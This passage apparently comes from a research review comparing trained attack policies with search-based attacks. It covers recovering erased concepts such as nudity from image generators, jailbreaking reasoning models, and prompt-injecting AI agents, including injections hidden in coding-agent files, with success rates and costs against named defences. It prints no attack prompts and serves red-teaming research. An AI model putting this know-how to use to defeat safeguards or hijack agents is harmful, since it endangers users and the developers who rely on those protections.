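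R(y_i) = (1/K) Σ_k [ ‖ε − ε_θ*(x_{t_k} | ∅)‖² − ‖ε − ε_θ*(x_{t_k} | y_i)‖² ],

where K is the number of noise levels, ∅ is the empty prompt and ε_θ* is the erased generator's prediction. A positive reward means that the prompt helped the generator predict the noise. GRPO turns the rewards into advantages and updates the language model, while the generator stays the same.

Suppose that the average error is 0.120 with the empty prompt and that the language model has written four prompts.

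| Prompt | Error | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.118 | 0.002 | −0.65 |
| B | 0.112 | 0.008 | 0.33 |
| C | 0.121 | −0.001 | −1.14 |
| D | 0.105 | 0.015 | 1.47 |

The mean reward is 0.006 and the standard deviation is about 0.0061, so prompt D has an advantage of (0.015 − 0.006)/0.0061, or about 1.47. The update makes B and D more likely and A and C less likely. Prompt A becomes less likely even though it did better than the empty prompt, because its reward is below the mean. The attacker can calculate all of this without generating a picture, even if none of the four prompts restores the concept.

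The empty prompt's error, b, has no effect on these advantages. If e_i is the error with prompt i and ē is the group's mean error, then

R_i − mean(R) = (b − e_i) − (b − ē) = ē − e_i.

The standard deviation doesn't depend on b either. If all four errors were higher by 0.020, every prompt would be worse than no prompt at all, yet D would still have an advantage of 1.47. Kolton and colleagues write that the advantages reward prompts for uncovering suppressed abilities because the reward measures improvement over the empty prompt. The reward does measure that improvement, but the advantages depend only on how the prompts in a group compare with one another.

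This cancellation requires all prompts in a group to share the same noise levels and noise draws. The paper's formulas imply that they do, because they use one empty-prompt prediction per noise level for the whole group. If each prompt had its own noise, subtracting the empty prompt's error on that noise would help by removing much of the variation caused by the random draws.

A continuous reward also has a drawback under GRPO. If eight prompts have almost the same effect, dividing by the standard deviation magnifies the tiny differences between their rewards, and the advantages are as large as in a group with one clear winner. Using the same noise for every prompt makes it more likely that these differences are real, but 12 noise levels are few for telling similar prompts apart. Li, Prabhudesai and colleagues used up to 250 noise samples per caption to distinguish pet breeds.

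### One picture at a time or one policy for all

Kolton and colleagues tested two versions of ReLAPSe. ReLAPSe-S trains the language model on a single picture and its prompt for up to 1,000 steps, stopping as soon as a prompt produces a picture with the erased concept. ReLAPSe-M trains one model on the whole set of pictures, drawing one at random each time, and doesn't stop early. The trained model can then rewrite any prompt without a reference picture or access to the loss.

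The table shows the share of prompts for which each attack recovered nudity from generators altered by eight erasure methods.

| Erasure method | No attack | UnlearnDiffAtk | ReLAPSe-M | ReLAPSe-S |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESD | 20.4% | 73.2% | 95.8% | 100% |
| FMN | 88.0% | 97.9% | 90.9% | 100% |
| SPM | 54.9% | 91.6% | 87.3% | 100% |
| UCE | 21.8% | 79.6% | 50.0% | 98.6% |
| EraseDiff | 0% | 2.1% | 0% | 19.0% |
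| SalUn | 1.4% | 18.3% | 7.0% | 58.5% |
| ScissorHands | 0% | 6.3% | 4.9% | 62.7% |
| AdvUnlearn | 7.7% | 21.8% | 84.5% | 93.7% |

ReLAPSe-S had the highest success rate against every method. The shared policy was far less consistent and beat UnlearnDiffAtk only against ESD and AdvUnlearn. It recovered nudity about half as often as ReLAPSe-S did against UCE, and its success rate against FMN was less than three percentage points above the rate without an attack.

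EraseDiff looks like the strongest defence, but attacks may fail against it because it left the generator unable to draw much of anything. *Memory Self-Regeneration* (Polowczyk, Polowczyk et al., 2025) measured picture quality with FID, which compares the statistics of generated and real pictures (lower is better). The original generator scored 17, EraseDiff 233, ScissorHands 129 and SalUn 34, while the other five methods scored between about 17 and 19. EraseDiff's generator kept drawing a clothed person and had lost much of its ability to draw other subjects. Against the five methods that preserved picture quality, ReLAPSe-S succeeded at least 93.7% of the time and ReLAPSe-M between 50% and 95.8%.

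The shared policy did better with objects, each tested with 50 prompts. Against ESD, it recovered churches in 84% of cases, parachutes in 94%, garbage trucks in 50% and tench, a freshwater fish, in 38%. In the same order, UnlearnDiffAtk's rates were 60%, 54%, 24% and 36%, and ReLAPSe-S's were 96%, 98%, 82% and 64%. Against FMN, the shared policy recovered tench and garbage trucks in 76% of cases each, while UnlearnDiffAtk recovered tench in 100% and garbage trucks in 98%.

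Some of the gap between the two versions may come from the number of attempts at each case rather than from sharing one policy. ReLAPSe-S can keep training on one case until it succeeds, while ReLAPSe-M divides its training among all the cases and has to succeed with the prompts it samples at the end.

### A search that uses the same loss without words

On Van Gogh's style, ReLAPSe does worse than an earlier attack, *ZIUM* (Yook, Jhun and colleagues, 2025). *ZIUM* also minimises the noise-prediction error on a target picture, but it doesn't produce a written prompt. A fixed network turns the target picture into a list of numbers. A captioning module, a network built to describe pictures, then converts these numbers into vectors that the generator can use in place of words. The attack uses gradients to adjust the captioning module until the vectors help the erased generator predict the noise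 in the target picture.

Kolton and colleagues wrongly list both ZIUM and P4D among attacks that get no direct feedback from the generator. ZIUM and ReLAPSe use the same loss to optimise different things.

The table compares their success rates.

| Concept | ESD: ZIUM | ESD: ReLAPSe-S | AdvUnlearn: ZIUM | AdvUnlearn: ReLAPSe-S |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nudity | 97.1% | 100% | 91.5% | 93.7% |
| Van Gogh's style | 86% | 44% | 88% | 74% |
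| Churches | 62% | 96% | 70% | 92% |
| Parachutes | 76% | 98% | 60% | 94% |

ZIUM did better on style and ReLAPSe-S did better on objects, though the two tied at 68% on Van Gogh's style against a third method, FMN. ZIUM may do better on style because its vectors come directly from the picture and can carry details of colour and brushwork that are hard to put into words, whereas an object such as a parachute is easy to name. Neither paper tests this explanation.

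The attacks also suit different attackers. ZIUM requires gradients from the generator and a way to feed vectors into it, so it works only for someone who runs the model. ReLAPSe produces ordinary text that anyone could type into a prompt box, although training it requires access to the generator's loss.

Yook and colleagues also trained ZIUM's captioning module on one picture and applied it to new pictures of the same concept without further training. Against ESD, this succeeded in 84.5% of attacks for nudity, 50% for Van Gogh's style and 48% for parachutes, compared with 97.1%, 86% and 76% when they trained the module on each picture. UnlearnDiffAtk, which starts a new search each time, reached 80.2%, 36% and 48% in the same tests. Reusing the module therefore worked at least as well as the older search, and it took about 12 seconds per attack instead of 24 minutes. The large drop for Van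 Gogh's style suggests that much of the per-picture attack's success there came from fitting the particular picture.

### When a better loss doesn't restore the concept

ReLAPSe's reward measures how well a prompt helps the generator reconstruct the whole reference picture. When the erased concept fills only a small part of the picture, a prompt can get a higher reward for improving the background than for recovering the concept. Suppose the erased concept is a parachute that covers 10% of the picture, and forest covers the rest. A prompt that lowers the error by 0.010 over the forest only gets a reward of 0.009, while a prompt that lowers the error by 0.050 over the parachute only gets a reward of 0.005.

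In *How Do Diffusion Classifiers Decide?*, Fathi, Ayar and colleagues (2026) found this kind of bias when they used Stable Diffusion 2, an image generator with no concepts erased, as a classifier. They compared it with OpenCLIP, which uses the same text encoder but matches pictures to captions directly. Changing a photograph's background reduced Stable Diffusion 2's accuracy far more than OpenCLIP's, so Stable Diffusion 2 was relying more on the background than on the object.

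The diffusion classifier also favoured large objects. In one test, the wrong caption misdescribed a small object but still described the largest one correctly. Accuracy fell sharply because the largest object dominated the error. OpenCLIP was much less vulnerable to this.

A prompt can also lower the error by describing the wrong object. The researchers gave the classifier pictures of two pieces of fruit in their natural colours and captions that stated the colour of one of them. It chose the other fruit's colour 64% of the time and the correct colour 21% of the time. OpenCLIP did worse, at 87% and 11%. Fathi and colleagues had the generator redraw a scene with a table and a round clock, and asked for a square table. Square shapes appeared on the clock, and the table hardly changed.

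These experiments did not involve erased generators or attack policies, so they show how the reward could go wrong but not that ReLAPSe's did. Some of ReLAPSe's published prompts contain a lot of scenery. One prompt for a church also describes the weather, the colour of the sky and the sea, none of which the erasure was meant to remove. But the prompt mentions the church several times, so its reward could have come from either the scenery or the church.

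Kolton and colleagues could check this by reporting how often the prompts with the highest rewards restored the concept, but they don't. They also don't compare their reward with another one under the same training. As with AutoInject's graded comparison, however, a misleading reward would not inflate the success rate, because a separate classifier checks the finished pictures.

The results for Van Gogh's style suggest that an attack can reach a low loss while only partly recovering the style. When ReLAPSe-S attacked ESD, the classifier ranked Van Gogh first in only 44% of cases but among its top three styles in 94%. The gap was similar for UnlearnDiffAtk, which minimises the same loss. Both attacks often produced images close to Van Gogh's style that the classifier assigned to another painter.

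### What the success rates leave open

Kolton and colleagues took the results for the other attacks from earlier papers. The figures for Van Gogh's style and for objects come from Zhang and colleagues, those for nudity from Polowczyk and colleagues, and those in the comparison with ZIUM from Yook and colleagues. The earlier papers' figures sometimes differ. With no attack, AdvUnlearn's generator produced nudity for 7.7% of prompts in one paper and 21.1% in another, and both figures appear in the ReLAPSe paper. P4D recovered Van Gogh's style from FMN in 54% of cases in one paper and 4% in another.

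These disagreements matter most for AdvUnlearn, where ReLAPSe-M has its largest lead over UnlearnDiffAtk on nudity, 84.5% to 21.8%. In *AEGIS*, Li and colleagues measured 64.8% for UnlearnDiffAtk against AdvUnlearn. With that figure, the lead shrinks from 63 percentage points to 20.

Some of the differences may come from how the papers define nudity. Yook and colleagues counted a picture as nude if a detector found any of nine exposed body parts, including bellies, feet and armpits, so a picture of someone in sandals could count as a success. Kolton and colleagues say they used the same classifiers as Zhang and colleagues, so their nudity comparison with ZIUM may compare results from two different tests.

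It is also unclear whether AdvUnlearn's defence was fully in place. According to Polowczyk and colleagues, AdvUnlearn works by retraining the text encoder, the part of the generator that turns a prompt into numbers. Kolton and colleagues write that they used CLIP, the standard text encoder, without changing its architecture, but this does not settle whether they loaded AdvUnlearn's retrained version. If they did not, much of the protection would have been missing. If they did, the high success rate may be because AdvUnlearn trains on adversarial variants close to the erased prompt, whereas ReLAPSe rewrites the whole prompt.

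A case counts as a success if any one of several sampled prompts works, so ReLAPSe's success rates also depend on how many prompts it samples for each case. Kolton and colleagues don't give this number. The rate without an attack comes from the original prompts, with no extra attempts.

A fairer baseline would be the same language model before reinforcement learning, with as many prompts per case. This control is especially important because the published prompts are simple. Nearly all the prompts for objects and for Van Gogh's style still name the erased concept and add description around it. Several of the nudity prompts add plain words for nakedness to an original prompt that had none. If a generator draws an erased concept when a longer prompt names it, the erasure has failed. But a language model could write such prompts without reinforcement learning, so the attacker may not have needed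 it to discover the failure.

The paper also claims that ReLAPSe learns strategies that transfer to other targets and other erased generators, but its results tables contain no test of this. Kolton and colleagues trained ReLAPSe-M on the entire set of target pictures and report no separate results for held-out prompts. They also don't report how well a policy trained against one erasure method works on a generator altered by another. High success rates against several methods show that the training procedure works on several targets, but not that one trained policy works on all of them.

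### Steering the generator and reading its insides

Reinforcement learning can also recover an erased concept without changing the prompt. Gao, Jiang and colleagues (2025) present RevAm in *Revoking Amnesia*. The method intervenes while the generator is making the picture. They tested it only on Flux, a newer generator that predicts at each step the direction in which the noisy picture should move. They found that erasure changes these directions. At the last step they compared, the cosine similarity between the predictions of the original generator and a version with the concept erased by ESD was 0.52, where 1 would mean the same direction.

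RevAm tries to redirect the erased generator by adjusting its predictions, without changing its weights or the prompt. At each step, a small policy network receives the generator's prediction and can rotate it by up to about 20 degrees and change its length by up to a quarter. The rotation stays within the plane defined by that prediction and the difference between the predictions with the prompt and with an empty prompt.

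RevAm's reward comes from the finished picture. For nudity, a specialised detector and two vision-language models (language models that can also interpret pictures) score how clearly the concept appears. This measures the attacker's goal more directly than a noise-prediction loss and doesn't require a reference picture. However, it again relies on judges that can be unreliable, and the attacker has to generate a complete picture for every score. RevAm also starts again for each prompt, with up to 15 rounds of three pictures, so it is per-instance optimisation. It took 2.4 minutes per prompt, compared with over 30 for UnlearnDiffAtk.

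RevAm got Flux to produce nudity in 91.7% of cases after a strong setting of ESD had erased the concept, compared with 70.6% for UnlearnDiffAtk and 14.7% with no attack. The original Flux had produced nudity for only 44% of the same prompts, so RevAm also pushed the generator towards nudity on prompts that would not have produced it before the erasure. RevAm was much less successful at recovering Van Gogh's style after erasure with ESD, and the classifier ranked that style first in only 6% of cases.

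The nudity detector and style classifier that determined success in these results had also supplied part of the reward, which gave RevAm an advantage. A test on recovering celebrities' faces gives better evidence that training with GRPO helped. RevAm needed an average of 2.4 rounds to pass a fixed recognition score, compared with 8.2 without GRPO.

An attacker using RevAm has to control the generation process. This is easy with a downloaded model but impossible for an ordinary user of an image service. ReLAPSe-M requires access to the generator's internal values only during training.

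Internal values can also guide attacks on language models. In *Attention-Guided Reward for Reinforcement Learning-based Jailbreak against Large Reasoning Models*, Lin, Niu and colleagues (2026) trained a small policy to choose how another language model should revise a jailbreak prompt. The targets were reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer. The reward came from the target's attention, the internal weights that determine how strongly each word influences the output. They labelled 100 attempts as successes or failures and fitted a straight line that separated the two groups by their attention patterns. The reward was higher the further a prompt fell on the successful side of the line.

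With the attention reward, the attack succeeded on 96% of requests against Qwen3-8B, compared with 88% when the reward was GPT-4's harm score and 82% when it was simply success or failure. GPT-4 also judged the final results, which should have favoured the policy trained on its scores. The attention reward is a proxy, like the noise-prediction loss, and the line that defines it has to be fitted separately for each target. But the finished prompts are ordinary text, so Lin and colleagues could reuse those that had worked on Qwen3-8B against two closed models without access to either model's attention. These prompts succeeded 64% of the time against OpenAI's o4-mini and 71% against Gemini 2.5 Flash.

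## What search and training cost

Whether amortisation saves anything depends on how many cases the attacker has. Let T be the number of queries to the target model during training, a the number of queries the trained policy makes per case, and b the number a search makes per case. Over n cases, the policy costs T + n·a queries and the search costs n·b. The two are equal at

n = T / (b − a).

The policy uses fewer resources than the search only when there are more cases than this. If b is no larger than a, the search uses fewer resources for any number of cases.

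### The break-even point for PISmith

Yin and colleagues published all the numbers that the formula needs for PISmith, the prompt injection policy that earns an exploration bonus while successes are rare. The policy went through 100 training cases 10 times and wrote 15 injections per case each time, so T is 15,000. In the tests, it wrote 10 injections per case. The researchers also counted the queries that three search methods made against the same target, Meta-SecAlign-8B. These methods were TAP, PAIR, and Strategy, which rewrites injections using a ready-made list of tactics.

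| Search | Queries per case | Break-even with PISmith | Queries for 1,700 cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| TAP | 48.3 | 392 cases | 82,110 |
| PAIR | 43.8 | 444 cases | 74,460 |
| Strategy | 114.2 | 144 cases | 194,140 |

PISmith used 32,000 queries for the same 1,700 cases, 15,000 in training and 17,000 in testing. For only 100 cases, it would have used 16,000 queries, while TAP would have needed 4,830.

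RL-Hammer trains against two targets at once, which doubles the number of training queries (T) to about 30,000 and doubles each break-even point. But half of those queries go to an undefended model, which an attacker may be able to run cheaply.

The number of queries the policy makes per case matters much less than T. A single PISmith attempt succeeded 87% of the time on average. If every attempt on every case had that chance of success and the policy stopped at its first success, it would need about 1.15 queries per case instead of 10. The break-even point with TAP would fall only from 392 cases to 318.

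More training can be a poor way to save queries. When Yin and colleagues trained on 300 cases from three sets of tasks, the single-attempt success rate rose from 87% to 99%. With as many passes and injections per case as the smaller training run, this would take 45,000 queries, 30,000 more than before. The average would fall from 1.15 queries per case to 1.01, so the extra training would save queries overall only after about 215,000 cases. The better policy is still useful to an attacker who gets one try, or who expects a failed injection to raise an alarm.

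### Easy targets and unequal success rates

A search usually stops when it succeeds, so b depends on the target. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability s and the search gives up after m attempts, the average number of queries is

b = (1 − (1 − s)^m) / s.

PAIR could make at most 50 queries per case in this comparison, and it averaged 43.8 because it often reached that limit without succeeding. Against a target where each attempt had a 30% chance of success, a search would need only about 3.3 queries per case on average. Even a learned policy that always succeeded on its first query would then need more than 6,000 cases to save as many queries as the 15,000 used to train it.

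Yin and colleagues give query counts only for Meta-SecAlign-8B, a hard target. When they attacked an undefended Qwen3-4B, the Strategy search succeeded in 99% of cases. PISmith succeeded in 92% of single attempts and in all cases within ten attempts, so training could add very little against that model.

On the hard target, counting queries per case understates PISmith's efficiency relative to the searches, because the searches mostly failed. TAP succeeded in 11% of cases, PAIR in 16% and Strategy in 21%, while PISmith succeeded at least once in nearly every case. TAP used about 440 queries per success, PAIR about 270, Strategy about 540, and PISmith about 19, including training. By this measure, PISmith's total queries match those of the searches after only 28 to 57 successes, provided the attacker does not mind which cases succeed.

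All three searches used the same untrained 4-billion-parameter model that PISmith started from. This keeps the size of the attacker equal but puts the searches at a disadvantage, because they depend on what their attacker model can already do. Hofer and colleagues had found that TAP succeeds more often with a stronger attacker model, so the searches' success rates here are probably well below what they could reach with one.

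### Paying again for a new target

The formula holds only if the target stays the same. If a developer releases a new model and the old policy no longer works, the attacker has to train again, which adds another T, and the policy needs another 392 cases on the new model to break even with TAP.

*Agent Against Agent* (Wang, Yin and colleagues, 2026) estimates that training a prompt injection policy takes 10,000 queries or more, which would cost over $100 with a commercial target such as GPT-5. The paper's system, PIMiner, stores what it learns as text instead of updating a model's weights. After each round of attacks, a language model sorts the successes into strategies and writes a file for each one, with a template, examples and the conditions under which it fails. For a new case, another model picks the most relevant files. The attacker model reads them, then has up to ten attempts.

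Building this library cost about $20. The researchers used eight pairings of a benchmark with a target model and 20 training cases for each, so ten attempts per case would come to at most 1,600 target queries. An attacker can keep the library when the target changes and add to it later. In a test with GPT-5.1, PIMiner succeeded on 16 of 30 AgentDojo cases. PIMiner saves on training but needs a capable attacker model, which has to read the strategies and the history of earlier attempts each time it writes an injection.

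At the other extreme, OpenAI trained an attack model, GPT-Red, against a varied group of defending models. OpenAI says this took as much computation as some of its largest post-training runs (the training that follows a model's initial training on text). Few outside attackers could afford that. OpenAI can spread the cost over many models and attacks, and it also uses GPT-Red's attacks to train its production models to resist them.

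A trained attacker can also search while it attacks. *GPT-Red* (2026) describes a tool that lets the attacker try a prompt on the defending model, read the result and revise the prompt before submitting a final version. When an attacker with fixed weights used this tool, successive queries succeeded more often than the same number of independent attempts. The advantage grew with the number of queries, so a trained attacker may also benefit from using more than one query on a hard case.

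### Counting computation instead of queries

Target queries can be a tiny part of the cost of a search. *AgenticRed* (2026) describes a search that improves the design of an automated attack system over ten generations. One run cost an estimated $500 to $1,000, nearly all of it for 360 hours of GPU time over five days. Queries to GPT-5 cost about $10. The GPUs hosted the attacker model, a judge and an open target model, and a count of GPT-5 queries would leave out their cost.

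*Risk Under Pressure* (Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues, 2026) counts floating-point operations, the basic arithmetic steps a computer performs. A model with N parameters needs about 2NL operations to process L tokens, and computing gradients adds about 4NL more. Attacks can then be compared on one scale even if they use different models or only some of them use gradients.

One comparison allowed ten queries each to GCG, PAIR and a template attack that puts each request into one of eight fixed disguises. Counting queries treats a GCG step and a template attempt as equal, although the GCG step takes far more computation. Each template query requires one answer from the target and one verdict from the judge, and PAIR adds a call to its attacker model. GCG also tests 128 changed suffixes and computes a gradient at each step, which together take as much computation as about 131 passes over the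 prompt. For a target with 8 billion parameters and a prompt of 100 tokens, that is about 210 trillion floating-point operations (TFLOP), while writing a 250-token answer takes the same target about 4 TFLOP.

The table gives the average computation needed to succeed on half of the requests in HarmBench, with the success rate after ten queries in brackets.

| Target | Template attack | PAIR | GCG |
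|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 0.5 billion parameters | 8.2 TFLOP (99%) | 15.5 (99%) | 20.0 (99%) |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion parameters | 22.8 (94%) | 38.9 (97%) | 399.7 (73%) |
| Tulu 3, after supervised training | 52.4 (50%) | not reached (42%) | not reached (31%) |
| Tulu 3, after all training stages | 25.7 (90%) | 72.4 (79%) | 503.6 (54%) |
| Qwen3-4B | 21.2 (86%) | 31.3 (98%) | not reached (36%) |
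| Qwen3-4B with extra safety training | 24.5 (83%) | 44.8 (75%) | 189.0 (67%) |

On the fully trained Tulu 3 model, GCG needed about 20 times as much computation as the template attack and still succeeded less often. Ehghaghi and colleagues found that Tulu 3 was most resistant after supervised training on example answers, and that later training reduced the computation needed to attack it. Extra safety training increased the computation needed to attack Qwen3-4B with PAIR or templates but made GCG more successful. The computation needed to attack that safety-trained model also varied by a factor of about five across kinds of harmful request.

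Larger models look much safer from GCG by this measure partly because of their size. GCG needed about 20 times as much computation on the larger of the two Qwen2.5 models as on the smaller one. The larger model has 14 times as many parameters, so each pass through it takes about 14 times as much computation even if it is no harder to attack. Someone who attacks a commercial model also pays the company's price per token rather than paying for the computation directly.

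The published totals also look too low. By the formula, the 8-billion-parameter judge uses 32 TFLOP to read about 2,000 tokens and give one verdict, which is more than the template attack's entire total on five of the six targets. The comparisons between attacks are therefore safer to use than the absolute figures.

Ehghaghi and colleagues tested no trained attack policy, but their rules for counting operations allow a rough estimate for PISmith, whose attacker has 4 billion parameters and whose target has 8 billion. If both process L tokens in each attempt, an attempt takes 2 × 4L + 2 × 8L = 24L billion operations. Training adds a forward pass and a gradient computation for the attacker, which take another 6 × 4L = 24L billion. Each training attempt therefore takes twice as much compute as a search attempt with the same attacker model, and the break-even point with TAP rises from 392 cases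 to 783.

The correction shrinks as the target grows. With a target 100 times the size of the attacker, updating the attacker's weights would add only about 3% to the compute. The number of target queries is therefore a good measure of compute when a small policy attacks a very large model, but a poor one for an attacker like GPT-Red, whose training is the main use of compute.

### A search led by a strong language model

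The search built into AutoDojo, the benchmark of Ma and colleagues, relies on a much stronger attacker model than the searches in the PISmith comparison. It looks for one injection for each combination of attacker goal and place where the attacker can leave text. In each of six rounds, Gemini 3.1 Pro reads a ranked list of the injections tried so far, analyzes why they may have succeeded or failed, and writes a new one. An injection's score is the number of user requests on which it works. The computation for each search is therefore spread across all the requests that lead the agent to the same text.

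Ma and colleagues gave four earlier attacks, including RL-Hammer and PISmith, the same number of agent runs as AutoDojo used in its six rounds. All targeted an agent built on GPT-4o-mini. Their table also includes AgentDojo's standard hand-written injection, which needs no search or training.

| Defence | Hand-written injection | Best earlier adaptive attack | AutoDojo |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58.6% | 23.1% | 52.4% |
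| DataFilter | 12.6% | 5.7% | 33.4% |
| PIGuard | 0% | 18.1% | 28.0% |
| Progent | 8.2% | 5.1% | 7.7% |

AutoDojo was the strongest adaptive attack against every defence except DRIFT and ROPE. DRIFT keeps the agent to a planned series of actions, and ROPE blocks sensitive actions whose details come from outside text. Against ROPE, AutoDojo tied with PISmith. Its lead against Progent is only about ten cases out of 389, which could easily be chance because Ma and colleagues ran each test once. Its leads against DataFilter and PIGuard are much too large to be chance.

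The hand-written injection was the most effective attack when there was no defence. AutoDojo could have matched it by returning it unchanged, but Ma and colleagues required a new text each time so they could measure what the search added. A real attacker would try the hand-written injection first and search only if it failed.

The equal budget was very small for the trained policies. If each of the 389 cases ran once per round, six rounds would total about 2,300 agent runs. PISmith's published settings for AgentDojo use 16 injections on each of 280 pairings of a task with an attacker goal, repeated ten times, for a total of 44,800 runs. A policy given about 5% of its usual training is likely to do badly, so the equal-budget test is stronger evidence of which attack suits a small budget than of which is better in general.

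Ma and colleagues therefore repeated the test with RL-Hammer and PISmith trained on their full published budgets. Both improved against nearly every defence, PISmith by a large margin, but AutoDojo was still the strongest attack against eight defences. This is good evidence that a search can beat a trained policy with far fewer queries.

However, the comparison favours AutoDojo in three ways. It started from a set of existing injections that included RL-Hammer's output, and AutoDojo's six rounds don't include the training of RL-Hammer. It searched directly on the banking, Slack and travel tasks used in the test, whereas PISmith trained on office tasks and had to apply what it had learned to new environments. Gemini 3.1 Pro is also far larger than the policies, which have 4 and 8 billion parameters. The search makes few queries partly because Google has already trained a model that can reason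 about why an injection failed.

AutoDojo can work without Gemini. Under PIGuard, it succeeded in 26.2% of cases with DeepSeek-v4-Flash in Gemini's place and in 24.9% with DeepSeek-v4-Pro. Running more rounds raised success only from 26.0% after two rounds to 30.8% after twelve, so an attacker with limited resources could stop early.

In *AutoPI*, Damianakis and Psounis (2026) later compared attacks at equal amounts of computation, which accounts for the size of the attacker's model. AutoPI is a search without training. It has a language model write an injection for each of 132 known techniques and then rework the ones that fail. One attempt used 0.6 seconds of GPU time, compared with 2.9 for AutoDojo and about 14 for PIMiner. CtH, a policy trained with reinforcement learning, used 1.8 seconds per attempt, or at least 4.7 when a share of its training is included. That share would shrink if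 the attacker used the policy for more attempts.

CtH nevertheless had the highest success rate at equal computation on AgentDojo when the target was Qwen3.6-35B, an open model, followed by the most successful version of AutoPI. Against Claude Haiku 5.5, the hardest target in the study, AutoPI's success rate was 20% to 50% higher, in relative terms, than those of the other adaptive attacks. A trained policy can thus be worth training even when the comparison counts computation, but the ranking changes with the target.

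### What a $10 attack can find

Null results from low-budget tests should be interpreted cautiously. *Domain-Conditioned Safety in Frontier Computer-Using Agents* (Saban, 2026) tested browser agents built on Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4. Hand-written injections failed in all 140 valid trials with multi-step tasks. Saban then ran an automated attack for about $10, which also failed in all 100 attempts.

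This attack is a random search that adds tokens to a hand-written injection and replaces half of those tokens in each round, with only success or failure as feedback. Saban calls it a reinforcement learning baseline, but it trains no model. It comes from AutoInject's published code, where it serves as a simple alternative to the trained policy.

Saban also made very few attempts, allowing five for each of ten pairs per model (two tasks combined with five injections). Even if each attempt had a 10% chance of success, all five would fail 59% of the time. No successes in ten pairs is compatible with a success rate of up to about 26% per pair at the 95% confidence level. Saban says the result does not limit what AutoInject's trained policy, RL-Hammer or an attacker with more queries could achieve.

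The experiment is more useful for estimating prices. Each attempt cost about 10 cents, because a browser agent takes many steps and reads screenshots. At that price, PISmith's 15,000 training queries would cost $1,500, and the 44,800 queries in its AgentDojo settings would cost nearly $4,500. Wang and colleagues' estimate for GPT-5 is about a cent per query, so the same training run can cost ten times as much with one kind of agent as with another.

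The successful attack that takes the least effort may need neither search nor training. Saban also hid hand-written instructions in files that coding agents load before they start work. The most effective version succeeded in all 40 trials with Sonnet 4.6, although every injection in the browser had failed against that model.

### When each approach is cheaper

A developer who wants one clear example of a fault should try known injections and then search, because training a policy would take thousands of queries for a single case. Search also takes fewer queries overall when the test set is small or the target will soon change. On an easy target, search may need so few queries that no realistic number of cases would justify training.

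Training a policy takes fewer total queries than searching when the attacker has hundreds or thousands of similar cases, the target stays the same, and a search would use many queries on each case. AgentDojo's first version has 629 cases, enough for a policy with T = 15,000 to break even with a search that uses 48.3 queries per case. A policy that needs 44,800 training queries would have to run about 1,170 cases against the same target to break even.

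The policy also has to work on cases outside its training set. If the attacker retrains it for each case, as ReLAPSe-S does for each picture, the training becomes part of b and can't be spread across cases.

Access to a strong language model strengthens the case for search over training, as AutoDojo's results suggest, especially when the attacker pays mainly for queries to the target. An attacker who can run only a small model has more to gain from training it. If the target is so well defended that neither approach succeeds even once, the formula doesn't apply, because T has no finite value until training starts to work.

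Besides costing money, failed attempts can lead a company to suspend accounts or investigate suspicious activity. Training then has an advantage that the formula leaves out, because the attacker can make most of the failed attempts on a private copy of the agent. Wang and colleagues point out that many production agents are open source, so an attacker can build a close imitation of one. A search can use the same copy, but it has to do so again for every new case, while a trained policy can write the next injection without further practice.

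## Whether attacks carry over to new requests and new target models

Researchers say an attack transfers when it succeeds on cases that weren't used to build it, but those cases can be new in four different ways. For example, a policy might learn to plant instructions in emails that make an office agent forward private files. It transfers to new requests if it still works when the attacker has a different goal or the user has given the agent a different task. It transfers to a new target model if it still works after the company switches the agent to another language model, and to a new defence if it still works after the company adds a filter to the old one. It may also transfer to a new benchmark, which usually changes the agent's tools, the kinds of task and the check for success at the same time.

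Evidence for one of these claims does little to support the others. RL-Hammer's 98% success rate against GPT-4o is evidence only of transfer to new requests, because training and testing used the same target and benchmark. ReLAPSe is claimed to transfer to other generators with erased concepts, but this has not been tested.

An attacker can reuse either a fixed prompt or a policy that writes a new prompt for each case. The policy should have the advantage when the requests change, but many policies can't adapt when only the target model changes, because they get no information about it. For example, the policy that Yin and colleagues trained in stages on progressively harder targets receives only the user's task, the attacker's goal and a description of where the injection will appear. For a given case, it therefore writes the same kind of prompt for every target model. As with a fixed prompt,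 its success on a new model depends on whether wording learned on other models still works, although the policy can supply more variants to try.

Tests also differ in how many attempts the attacker gets against the new target, with some allowing one and others ten. Some let the attacker read each result before trying again, so their success rates reflect a new search against that target as well as what carried over.

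### Fixed prompts on other models

Zou and colleagues reported in their 2023 paper on GCG that universal suffixes worked on both open and proprietary models. *Why do universal adversarial attacks work on large language models?* (2023) described the transfer of such attacks as an open problem. Meade and colleagues reported in 2024 that these suffixes often fail on models other than those used to build them. Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025), in *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*, also describe transfer as inconsistent, especially against models with heavy safety training.

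The survey by Xu and colleagues has more recent figures for 13 jailbreak methods, not including GCG. The researchers built prompts on four source models (DeepSeek-v3, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3 8B) and sent them to three others (Gemma 3 27B, Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.2 3B). The table shows seven of the methods. The first column of figures gives each method's average success rate when run separately against each of ten models, and the second gives the success rate of finished prompts on the three new models. The transfer ratio is the success rate on a new model divided by the rate on the source.

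| Method | Run separately on each model | Finished prompts on new models | Average transfer ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLM-Adaptive (the template and random search of Andriushchenko and colleagues) | 58% | 43% | 0.46 |
| PAP (persuasive rewording) | 49% | 36% | 0.90 |
| ReNeLLM (disguises the request as another task) | 67% | 32% | 0.43 |
| PAIR | 50% | 28% | 1.34 |
| DrAttack | 26% | 11% | 2.62 |
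| GPTFuzzer (mutated templates) | 52% | 8% | 0.31 |
| CipherChat | 27% | 4% | 0.14 |

An attack method can work on many models even if the individual prompts it finds do not. GPTFuzzer succeeded about half the time when it could search against each target model, but its finished prompts rarely worked on a new one. The two success rates were measured on different models, which may explain part of the gap.

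The ratios are easy to misread because a low success rate on the source model inflates them. DrAttack has the highest ratio, yet its prompts worked only 11.4% of the time on new models. In the survey's main tests, it had succeeded 49.5% of the time on DeepSeek-v3, 37% on Qwen2.5-7B, 15.5% on Llama 3 8B and 2.5% on Claude 3.7 Sonnet. If its prompts transferred at the same 11.4% rate whichever of these models they came from, the four ratios would be 0.23, 0.31, 0.74 and 4.6, with an average of about 1.5. Claude alone would raise the average above 1, because the attack hardly ever worked there.

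Xu and colleagues explain ratios above 1 in a similar way. A prompt that fails against a well-defended source can still get past a weaker target. A high ratio may therefore reflect the difference between the two models more than any quality of the prompt.

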